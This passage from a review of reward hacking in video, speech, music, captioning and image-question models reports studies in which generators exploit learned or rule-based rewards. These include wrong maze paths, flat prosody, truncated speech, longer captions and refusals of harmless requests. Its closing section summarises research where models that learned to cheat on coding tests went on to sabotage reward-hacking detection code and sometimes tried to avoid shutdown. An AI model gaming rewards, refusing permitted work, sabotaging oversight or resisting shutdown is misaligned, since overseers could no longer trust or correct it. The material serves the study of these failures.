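The published schedule also uses many of those 600 steps to train only the reward model, so the generator received at most about 300 updates. With the best fixed reward, dynamic degree took 850 updates to fall below 30. A longer run would be needed to tell whether CORE prevents the collapse or only delays it.

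### A judge that rewarded wrong turns

A generated video can also show convincing movement that fails to complete the task. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a five-billion-parameter video generator to solve mazes. Given a picture of a maze, the model produces a clip of a ball travelling from start to goal. After supervised training on example solutions, they applied GRPO with several rewards. One came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model prompted to judge whether the clip solved the maze. The table gives results on regular grid mazes, in percent.

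| Training | Exact best path | Reached the goal | Steps correct before first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 33.3 | 76.4 | 60.6 |
| Vision-language judge | 11.1 | 55.6 | 42.4 |
| Exact path only | 58.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Exact path and partial progress | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |

Training with the judge made the generator worse at mazes. Liu and colleagues found that the judge gave high scores to clips of a ball moving smoothly and steadily along a wrong path. It also gave a perfect score to a clip with visible glitches and reported none. The paper does not plot the judge's score during training, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from exploiting the judge and how much from learning on unreliable scores.

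The replacement reward uses a program that tracks the ball and compares its path with the known solution:

$$R=0.3\,E+0.5\,P+0.2\,F$$

E is 1 if the whole path is correct and 0 otherwise. P is the share of steps completed before the first error, and F is the share of the background that stays unchanged. A clip that goes wrong after six steps of a ten-step solution but leaves the maze unchanged scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A perfect clip scores 1. The exact-path reward alone did almost as well, which suggests that checking the answer mattered much more than giving credit for partial progress.

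Liu and colleagues included the fidelity term F because the generator could otherwise score well by removing walls in later frames. F is a weak safeguard, since altering a tenth of the background lowers the reward by only 0.02. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, exact solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6% while the fidelity of the maze fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. At these weights, the lost fidelity lowers the reward by about 0.04, and the extra exact solutions alone raise it by about 0.08. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop in fidelity, but a generator that had learned to damage the puzzle to get a better path would produce this pattern.

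The other results were also uneven. Exact matches rose from 65.3% to 94.4% on three-dimensional mazes but fell from 56.9% to 47.9% on irregular ones. On mazes with traps, they rose from 38.9% to 90.3%, but there were no exact matches when these mazes appeared in two unfamiliar visual styles.

### Pass or fail, and ties between good clips

Most prompts have no known solution to check against, so rewards for them still depend on human judgement. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors at Tencent Hunyuan, changed both what annotators were asked and how their answers were used. Annotators watched one clip at a time and marked it pass or fail on a single quality, such as whether bodies keep their shape or objects obey physics. When five annotators tried both this method and pairwise comparison, they agreed on 77% of single clips and 55% of pairs. Agreement beyond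 chance was also higher for single clips, though only moderate.

Each passing clip then counts as the winner against any failing clip, even one from a different prompt. Reward models trained on these cross-prompt pairs were about as accurate as those trained on same-prompt pairs (79.5% and 79.2% on clips from other generators), and developers can use prompts that have only one clip. But cross-prompt pairs could also teach the reward model to favor clips with easy subjects. GRPO removes part of this error because it compares clips from the same prompt, so a bonus shared by all of them cancels out. A bonus for showing fewer people would remain if the number of people varied between those clips.

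The second change concerns the gaps between good clips. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss pushes passing clips above failing ones but puts no limit on differences among those that pass, so the reward model can greatly overrate one style of passing clip. Lian and colleagues therefore also train on pairs of passing clips, with the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Δ is the difference between their scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they are two points apart. Unlike VideoReward, this method does not treat two failing clips as tied, because one may be much worse than the other.

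The loss has to lower outliers' scores relative to those of the other clips. Compressing all the scores evenly would not help, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. Consistent with this, Lian and colleagues found smaller advantages for the top-ranked clips during training.

The rewards were tested by training HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO for up to 500 steps. Human fidelity is a VBench-2.0 score for people's anatomy, clothes and identity.

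| Reward | Reward-model accuracy | Human fidelity | VideoReward motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| VideoReward motion quality | – | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward, no ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| SoliReward, all ties | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| SoliReward, ties between passing clips | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The benefit carried over to the trained generator, though the reward models' nearly equal accuracies would not have predicted it. Another variant added a pass/fail classification loss, as RewardDance does. Its accuracy stayed at 78.3%, but the trained generator's human fidelity fell to 0.883.

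The table is weaker evidence about reward hacking. The generator trained on VideoReward's motion score scored lower on it than the one trained on SoliReward, so it had not over-optimised its own reward. Lian and colleagues also report no human ratings of the trained generators. Most of the improvement over the version without ties came from the identity score, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while the anatomy score barely changed. Identity is easier to preserve in a clip with little movement, and the paper gives no measurement of movement in the trained generators' clips.

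## Speech and music models

Synthetic speech has to contain the right words, sound like the right speaker and have natural *prosody* (the pattern of pitch, rhythm and stress). Automatic measures check words and voices fairly well, but none is reliable for prosody. Music is even harder to check, because a request for calm piano music has no single correct answer. Developers therefore ask listeners which of two voices has more natural pitch, or which of two music clips has better sound quality or is more musical. For models that describe sounds in text, people choose the caption that is more accurate and reads more naturally.

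MusicRL, a 2024 Google project, was an early attempt to train a music generator with reinforcement learning, partly on users' choices between clips. In *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched the literature in March 2025 and found that 30 of about 500 candidate papers applied preference learning to audio. This 6% doesn't measure how common preference learning is in audio research as a whole, because most of the candidates contained keywords from both fields. Evidence on reward hacking in audio is also limited. Most of the failures described below were each reported in only one paper, usually by the developers of a remedy, and few papers count how often the failure occurred.

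### Generators and their rewards

Many speech generators are language models that predict sound tokens one at a time, and a decoder turns the tokens into a waveform. These models give every token a probability, so DPO and GRPO work much as they do for text. Flow-based generators turn noise into a spectrogram, a map of the sound's frequencies over time. Training them with GRPO requires the random sampler that Flow-GRPO introduced for images. Alibaba's CosyVoice 3 combines the two approaches, with a language model choosing tokens that carry the words and a flow model adding the voice and fine acoustic detail.

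The table lists the main rewards. Only the last two learned from people's choices between outputs.

| Reward | What produces the score | What the scoring model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription accuracy | A speech recogniser's transcript, compared with the text | Transcribed speech |
| Speaker similarity | A comparison of two voices' numerical descriptions | Recordings of known speakers |
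| Predicted listening score | A network such as DNSMOS that estimates listeners' ratings | Ratings of single clips |
| Emotion | A classifier's confidence in the requested emotion | Emotion labels |
| Text-audio similarity | A network such as CLAP that matches sounds to text | Sounds with captions |
| Sequence probability | The generator's own probabilities | No separate scoring model |
| Music preference | A reward model | Mostly choices between clips |
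| Caption preference | A reward model | Choices between captions |

### Clear words in a flat voice

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a token-based generator on Korean call-centre speech and then applied GRPO with the reward

$$R=\frac{1}{0.6/U_c+0.4/U_\ell}$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. U_c falls as the recogniser's transcript contains more errors, and U_ℓ rises with the recogniser's confidence. If either score is low, the reward drops sharply. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.5, whereas a weighted average would give 0.66. Neither score directly rewards varied intonation.

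The next table shows the results. The character error rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters in the transcript. The Elo ratings come from 596 votes by 27 listeners, who chose the clip with more natural pitch and flow.

| Training | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO on transcription and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
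| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

GRPO made the words clearer but the speech much less natural. The original model scored 396 Elo points higher, which on the usual scale means that listeners would prefer it about 91% of the time. Pitch also varied less after training. A recogniser can probably transcribe careful, even speech easily, and nothing in this reward favoured a livelier delivery.

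Adding speaker similarity to the reward raised the similarity scores, but the generator often failed to stop after finishing the text. Shin and colleagues suggest that this was partly reward hacking. However, an error rate of 43% should have greatly reduced the generator's reward, and the paper has no reward curve that would distinguish hacking from an ordinary training failure.

To fix this, Shin and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO, each on 200 new human comparisons. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so nothing held the generator close to the original. Listeners preferred the speech from all three rounds to the GRPO versions, but only the second round beat the model from before preference training. Its 40-point lead implies that listeners would prefer it about 56% of the time, which could be chance with so few votes. Shin and colleagues suggest that later comparisons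 carry less information. This would explain a plateau after round 2, but not the 126-point fall that followed.

*EmphTTS* (2026) cites flattened prosody as a known problem and adds a reward for emphasising particular words. This is a reasonable way to put some prosody back into the objective, but the paper doesn't independently confirm how common the flattening is.

### Clicks, harsh consonants and missing endings

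Rewarding expressiveness directly can cause different faults. DiffRO, a 2025 method, passes a reward's gradients back to the generator through the speech tokens. In *RRPO* (2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues used DiffRO with an emotion classifier as the reward. They heard the generator adding mouth clicks and harsh plosives (consonants such as "p" and "t"), which raised the classifier's score. Twenty Mandarin speakers then rated speech from four versions of CosyVoice 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

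| Version | Emotional expressiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised training on emotional speech | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Wang, Gao and colleagues describe the loss of naturalness under DiffRO as severe, but the naturalness rating fell by only 0.04, well within the margin of error. Listeners also found the speech more emotional than before. The artifacts may have been obvious in some clips and absent from most, but the paper gives no count of them.

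RRPO keeps DiffRO's training method but makes the classifier harder to fool. It softens the emotion labels, giving the correct one of five emotions a target of 0.92 instead of 1. It also splices pieces of one recording into another and blends their labels, and it trains the classifier on internal features altered to cause mistakes. The new classifier was more accurate on three sets of emotional recordings, improving from 64% to 82% on one of them. A more direct test would have been to add clicks to ordinary recordings and check whether the score still rose.

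Speech can also lose its ending. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, wanted CosyVoice 2 to stop skipping, repeating and mispronouncing words. They had found that its errors were more frequent when it was less certain about the next token. Their method, GOAT, therefore rewards token sequences that the model already considers probable:

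$$R(a)=p(a)^{1/T}$$

Here p(a) is the original model's probability for the whole sequence a. GOAT trains the generator to produce each sequence with probability proportional to this reward. At T = 1 the target is the original model's distribution, and a lower T shifts probability towards sequences that were already likely.

During training, the generator sometimes began to produce abruptly shorter sequences, which cut the speech off early. The formula suggests that this happened because every extra token multiplies p(a) by a number below 1, so long sequences score lower. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the first 50 tokens of a 100-token sequence are 194 times as probable as all 100. Stopping halfway then gets a higher reward unless the original model assigns a stop there less than 1/194 of the probability it assigns a stop at the proper end.

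Liu, Fang and colleagues limited the problem by lowering T gradually from 1 to 0.825 and using a learning rate that rises briefly and then falls. Their tests support the learning-rate schedule more clearly than the gradual change in T, because sequence length suddenly dropped when the learning rate was fixed. With T at 0.825 from the start, training looked more stable, but the final error rate was higher. Values of T below 0.825 made the hacking start earlier. The paper does not report how many clips were cut short, and its error rates for the runs that ended in hacking come from before the hacking began.

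When training stayed stable, GOAT reduced the error rate on difficult Chinese sentences from 13.7% to 6.6% with plain random sampling. With CosyVoice 2's default sampler, which already discourages repetition, the error rate fell from 8.2% to 6.3%.

### Balancing several rewards

Each automatic score covers only part of what makes speech good, so it is natural to combine them. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained the flow models in CosyVoice 3 and F5-TTS on transcription accuracy, speaker similarity and DNSMOS. They report that training on a single reward often improved that score but worsened others, though they give no figures for those runs.

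They tried two ways to combine the rewards. The first assigned each prompt at random to one reward, which scored all the clips generated for that prompt, so rewards with different scales never mixed within a GRPO group. This worked, but the scores fluctuated early in training as different groups pushed the model in different directions.

The second method, which they adopted, evens out the rewards' influence by dividing each one by its standard deviation in the current batch, then adds the results with chosen weights. Increasing the weight on DNSMOS still made that score rise faster at the expense of speaker similarity, which rose more slowly.

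Wang, Tian and colleagues looked for hacking of the speaker-similarity reward and did not find it. To check for overfitting, they measured similarity with a second network that training had not used. For CosyVoice 3 in Chinese, similarity rose from 0.830 to 0.859 on the network used in training and from 0.777 to 0.804 on the second network. Ten native speakers per language also compared 30 samples and preferred the trained versions, both overall and for voice similarity.

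However, a further rise in held-out similarity does not necessarily mean a more faithful voice, because real recordings scored 0.755 on this measure, lower than CosyVoice 3 did even before training. Speech also became slightly less intelligible. On a test in nine languages, held-out similarity rose in all nine, but the error rate rose in seven, most in French, from 10.7% to 11.7%.

This experiment did not test separately for flattened intonation. The listeners' overall preference makes severe flattening unlikely, but they could have preferred a slightly flatter voice because it sounded cleaner. The lack of a reported problem is therefore much weaker evidence about intonation than about voice similarity.

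### A learned reward for music

*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for music on about 17,500 pairs of clips from four public collections. One collection contained only ratings by professional musicians, which the paper converts into comparisons. Existing networks turn the music and prompt into 2,048 numbers, and a small network converts these into a score. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss and treats a tie as half a win for each clip.

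TuneJury predicted 70.9% of choices on held-out pairs. Differences in taste may leave little room for improvement. Two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from a related test and agreed with the recorded votes 63% and 70% of the time. TuneJury's scores correlate much better with ratings of musicality (0.61) than with ratings of how well a clip fits its prompt (0.25). On a test with four generators and a set of real recordings, people rated the real recordings highest, but TuneJury ranked them third.

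Kim and colleagues then optimised against TuneJury in two ways. One adjusts a generator's starting noise, as ReNO does for images. The other generates 900 clips and fine-tunes the generator on the 90 with the highest scores. MAD measures how far the generated music is from a reference set of 706 instrumental tracks.

| Method and generator | TuneJury score | MAD | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
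| Noise, SAO-small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |
| Fine-tuning, FluxAudio-S, low learning rate | −0.26 → −0.10 | 1.76 → 2.05 | 0.092 → 0.111 |
| Fine-tuning, FluxAudio-S, high learning rate | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 | 0.092 → 0.116 |

TangoFlux, which started with the lowest reward, improved on every measure. SAO-small started with a higher reward, and as that reward rose, its output moved away from the reference music, as measured by MAD. Hong and colleagues saw a similar difference between a weaker and a stronger image generator. Kim and colleagues treat the rise in MAD as a sign of reward exploitation, but it is weaker evidence than a listening test because music can differ from the 706 reference tracks without being worse.

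In a second paper from the group, *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an instrumental music generator with each clip's TuneJury score as an extra input, then requested high scores when generating. TuneJury's scores partly track the presence of singing, and the generator learned to insert vocal-like sounds.

To address this, the developers removed the vocals from each training recording before scoring it. With otherwise identical settings, this reduced FAD-CLAP, another measure of distance from reference music, from 0.515 to 0.337. Vocal-like remnants still appeared occasionally, so the developers ran a vocal-removal program on the finished clips three times. This cleans up the output but doesn't stop the generator from producing the remnants. As with the attractive faces, the reward model may simply have learned what many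 people like.

### Captions that grow too long

Audio captioning runs in the other direction, from sound to text. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on people's choices between captions and used it to fine-tune a small captioning model. In early experiments, the model learned to raise its reward with overlong captions and sometimes with repeated words. The paper does not say how often. The remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when a caption's length L exceeds an expected length of 13:

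$$\alpha\,\frac{(L-13)^2}{L}$$

With α = 0.4, the setting for public data, the penalty subtracts 0.11 from the reward for a caption of length 15 and 0.98 for one of length 20. The reward model's scores range from 0 to 1, so at length 20 the penalty cancels nearly all of even the highest score. The penalty does not address repetition in short captions.

Hegde and colleagues compared the trained model's captions with the original's. The table shows the trained model's win rates according to the reward model and people. The difficult clips are ones on which the original model tended to fail.

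| Test clips | Wins according to the reward model | Wins according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Public, ordinary | 51.8% | 48.0% |
| Public, difficult | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| Proprietary, ordinary | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| Proprietary, difficult | 69.9% | 59.1% |

Even with the length penalty, the reward model overstated the improvement on all four sets by 4 to 11 percentage points. When Hegde and colleagues roughly doubled the reward model's public training data to 2,422 comparison pairs, the human win rate on ordinary public clips rose from 43.6% to 48.0%. The trained model was still no better than the original, which already did well on those clips and had little room for improvement.

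## Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model answers in text, and its reward model normally receives the picture, the question and the answer. The reward model should check the answer against the picture, but it can often predict which answers people preferred from the wording alone, because good and bad answers in the training data tend to be worded differently. Training against such a reward improves the wording without making the answers match the picture more accurately.

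Suppose a user asks what two dogs are doing in a photograph that shows them lying on a beach. One answer is "Two golden retrievers race through the surf after a red ball, their wet coats shining in the evening light." The other is "They are lying on the sand." Suppose the reward model gives the first answer 1.5 points more for its vivid wording and subtracts only 0.5 for contradicting the picture. The wrong answer then leads by one point, the same lead that was enough for a rare type of image to dominate the optimal policy's output at β = 0.1. Without the photograph, it would still rank first, with a lead of 1.5 points. One way to detect the problem is therefore to remove the pictures and measure how much the reward model's accuracy drops.

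### Reward models that hardly need the picture

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *The Devil Is in the Details* on reward models built from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. They used three public collections of comparisons. VLFeedback contains judgements by AI models, RLHF-V contains human corrections, and POVID's losing answers are good answers with invented details inserted. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection as the training data.

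| Pictures in training | Pictures in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Reward models that never received a picture were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than those that always did. Some of the text-only models' success could be legitimate, since general knowledge is enough to reject an answer about a horse reading a newspaper. But general knowledge should work equally well on the other collections, where the text-only models did poorly.

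The reward models that used images also did much worse on unfamiliar data. Each of the three was trained on one collection and tested on the other two, and average accuracy fell from 91.4% on familiar data to 68.1% across the six unfamiliar tests. The model trained on POVID fell from 100% to 47.8% in one of these tests, slightly worse than guessing.

To link this drop to the wording, Li and colleagues divided each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only reward model judged correctly and pairs it misjudged. The reward models that also took images as input were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. Part of that gap would appear even without shortcuts, because pairs that one reward model misjudges tend to be hard for others.

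Length is the easiest cue to find. The longer answer won 67.8% of the comparisons in RLHF-V and 59.8% in VLFeedback, but only 31.5% in POVID, so a preference for length learned from one collection can be wrong for another. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that length no longer predicted the winner, text-only accuracy fell only slightly, which shows that other cues remain. In POVID, the inserted details often had nothing to do with the question, so a reward model could learn to penalize irrelevant details without checking whether they were true.

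The remedy trains two reward models side by side on the same comparisons, one with pictures and one without. Each comparison gets the weight

$$w=\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{full}}+L_{\text{text}}}$$

where L_text is the loss of the text-only model and L_full the loss of the model with pictures. The weight multiplies L_full during training. If wording settles a comparison, the losses might be 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a weight of 0.25. If wording points to the wrong answer, they might be 1.2 and 0.3, which gives 0.8. The second comparison then counts about three times as much as the first. After training, developers discard the text-only model, so scoring costs nothing extra.

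The reward model's average accuracy across the six unfamiliar settings rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, so it still gets more than one in five unfamiliar pairs wrong. Its accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions with two and four billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from an unchanged InternVL2-8B. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers on three benchmarks. One of them, MMHal-V, measures invented details, and a higher rating on it is better. Each cell gives the rating with the ordinary reward model, then with the reweighted one.

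| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

When the ordinary reward model trained on POVID chose the best of 64 answers, its choices rated worse on LLaVA-Bench than unselected answers. The same happened on MM-Vet with the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V. Selection with the reweighted versions did not lower ratings in this way. Best-of-64 selection optimizes the reward much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, so these results don't show how well the reweighted rewards would work in training.

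### Training against invented details

Developers often use preference training to reduce *hallucination* in these models, which here means describing things that are not in the picture. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt with a model called LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers for about $3,000. Their instructions were to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break ties.

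The reward model started from a vision-language model with the same weaknesses as the policy, and in early runs it sometimes missed details the policy had invented. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it extra facts about each picture, such as five captions from an existing dataset. If the policy described a red ball on the beach, the reward model could check that claim against the captions as well as the picture. The full method also penalised long answers and wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

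Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-parameter policy's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 86.3 to 93.4. Its score on MMHal-Bench, 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the policy exploiting the reward model with longer answers. The full method scored 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench, but it added both the captions and the penalties, so this comparison doesn't isolate the captions' effect.

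In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators rewrite the false phrases in a single answer instead of comparing two answers. Two long answers usually have different mistakes, which makes it hard to say which is better. The corrected version became the preferred answer and the original became the rejected one. They collected corrections for 1,400 prompts, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments per answer.

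They trained on these pairs with a form of DPO that replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unchanged}}\log p_i+\gamma\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{corrected}}\log p_i\Big]$$

Here p_i is the probability of token i given everything before it. With γ = 5, each corrected token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. N is the sum of these weights, and dividing by it prevents longer answers from getting higher scores.

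People then labelled the hallucinations in each model's answers to 146 prompts. RLHF-V started from the model Muffin, and VQAv2 is an existing set of questions about pictures, with answers written by people.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| LLaVA | 80.8% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6% |
| Muffin | 74.7% |
| Muffin trained on VQAv2, without preferences | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 57.5% |
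| RLHF-V | 55.5% |

Ordinary training on VQAv2 produced half of the improvement from Muffin to RLHF-V, and the corrections produced the other half, a drop of 9.6 points. The weighted loss's two-point advantage over ordinary DPO amounts to about three answers and could easily be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues argue that small corrections keep superficial cues out of the comparisons and so prevent reward hacking. Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because their text-only reward model picked the preferred response in 85.5% of RLHF-V's held-out pairs. A reward model fitted to these pairs is therefore likely to learn from wording. The human labels still indicate that Yu and colleagues' own policy became more accurate.

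*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected far more human judgement. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored and ranked answers to about 30,000 questions on images, video and safety, and wrote down their reasons, producing over 120,000 comparisons. The reward model learned to write a critique of each answer before scoring it. On a small test set, a reward model without critiques ranked all the answers to a question correctly about 50% of the time. The model that wrote critiques did so about 17 points more often, and it reached about 90% when given human critiques instead of its own. Most of its remaining errors therefore came from critiques that missed what was wrong with an answer.

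Zhang and colleagues then trained several models with a version of DPO that gives more weight to comparisons with a large reward gap. For the largest, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the average MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but 37 of the 96 answers (38.54%) contained a hallucination both before and after training. The answers may have become more informative, or merely more appealing to GPT-4o, which rated them. On a separate measure, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell slightly, from 8.5% to 7.7%.

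### Fewer mistakes by naming fewer things

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by describing less of the picture. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested four public preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each version described 500 photographs whose objects were already known.

| Model | Invented share of object mentions | Share of real objects named | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption |
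|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four invented fewer objects and also named fewer real ones. To separate these effects, Lee raised the score of the original model's end-of-answer token, making it stop earlier, until it named the same share of real objects as each trained version. Stopping early reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On a second set of 500 photographs, the figures were 58%, 61% and 74%.

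Some versions still improved on the original model when compared at equal coverage. RLAIF-V's invented share was four to five points lower, while HA-DPO had no measurable advantage. A comparison at equal length would miss most of this effect because the trained versions still write long captions, and RLAIF-V's are slightly longer than the original's.

Making the trained versions write more did not restore the missing objects. For the three with large losses, it recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, and about 95% of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption. The original model's caption of the same photograph named about half of the objects the trained versions had missed.

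Lee doesn't claim to know how training produced these losses. CHAIR-DPO comes closest to reward hacking, because its reward is based on the CHAIR metric, which counts invented objects, and it improved on that same metric. Whether its captions are worse depends on their use. A blind person in an unfamiliar kitchen may need to know about the knife on the counter more than they need an error-free caption. The result comes from one model released in 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

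Two other methods target invented details more directly. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model to find the tokens that contribute to a hallucination and reduces the advantage of only those tokens, which avoids penalising the accurate parts of an answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), which is for models that reason at length before they answer, uses deliberately hallucinated reasoning as the losing side of its comparisons. POVID's losing answers also contained deliberate errors, and a reward model could recognise them 99.5% of the time without seeing the image, so comparisons of this kind should go through the same image-removal test before training.

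### Length, false claims and unused pictures

Preference training can make answers longer. Sun and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against their first reward model lengthened answers without reducing hallucinations, though they do not report how much longer the answers became. In Lee's test, however, three of the four versions wrote shorter captions than the original. The preference comparisons probably explain both results, since some collections favour long answers and others favour short ones.

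There is much less evidence that preference training causes models to agree with a user's false claim about a picture. In one example, Sun and colleagues asked models for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the photograph showed a parked motorcycle with no rider. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with more supervised training answered that it was a man. Preference training can't have caused these errors, because neither model had received it. LLaVA-RLHF, which had, noted that the motorcycle was parked but still discussed whether the rider might be a man, a woman or non-binary. This is a small improvement in a single case.

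POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, offers broader but less direct evidence. RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate on it than the original model. Lee reproduced that accuracy to within 0.8 points by changing only how readily the original model answered "yes". After preference training, then, the model answered "yes" at a different rate but showed no sign of recognizing objects better. A model that says "no" more often will reject more false claims, but also more true ones. POPE doesn't include users who insist on a mistake, so it can't measure whether a model gives in under pressure.

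The clearest evidence on answers that ignore the picture comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models on questions with images, some harmless and some risky, where the model should answer the first kind and refuse the second. Their rewards were automatic rules, not predictions of human preference. One rule scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A second also looked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added points for mentioning visual evidence, which it again checked by keyword. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged what share of the answers were reward hacking:

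| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Models trained with the first reward learned to refuse harmless requests whatever the picture showed. Even for a model with 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. The third reward was meant to make answers depend more on the picture, but it increased hacking at every model size, because a model can mention likely objects without using the picture.

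The training caused these failures. Models that were the same size and differed only in the reward used to train them hacked at different rates. In several runs, hacking was also more common than average among answers whose reward had risen during reinforcement learning.

Yao and colleagues describe a model that gave the right answer about a chart but invented the visual evidence for it. Wang and colleagues report similar reasoning from invented visual premises in their survey of reward hacking. A reward that checks only the final answer can't discourage this. When Yao and colleagues used a vision-language model to check the evidence, hacking on charts fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. They used the keyword checker on safety questions and the vision-language model on charts, so some of the difference between the checkers' results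 could come from the task.

For learned preferences, it has not been shown that a reward model that ignores images leads the policy to ignore them too. Li and colleagues showed that reward models can rank answers without the image, but they didn't train a policy to test its effect. Lee's results suggest that the effect depends on the training method. Of the four preference-trained versions, only RLAIF-V showed a large, image-dependent preference for real objects.

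### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit one reward might also start to misbehave on unrelated tasks. The main evidence comes from coding. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks they knew it could exploit. One cheat ended the test program early with a signal that every test had passed.

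After the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts improved its behaviour in conversation but left problems in tasks where it acted more independently. In another run, the researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

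The reward in this study came from automatic tests, not from a model of human preferences. The researchers supplied the cheats, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen without their help. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, found a similar spread from cheating to other misbehavior in GPT-4.1 after supervised training on about a thousand examples of mostly harmless cheating, such as filling an answer with words that a grader looked for. The model sometimes tried to avoid being shut down. That study used no reinforcement learning and no learned reward.

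There appears to be no comparable test on models that answer questions about images. Yao and colleagues trained such models on exploitable rewards but tested them on the same kinds of question. A proper test would train one model on a flawed preference reward and another on a sound one, then compare them on unrelated tasks.

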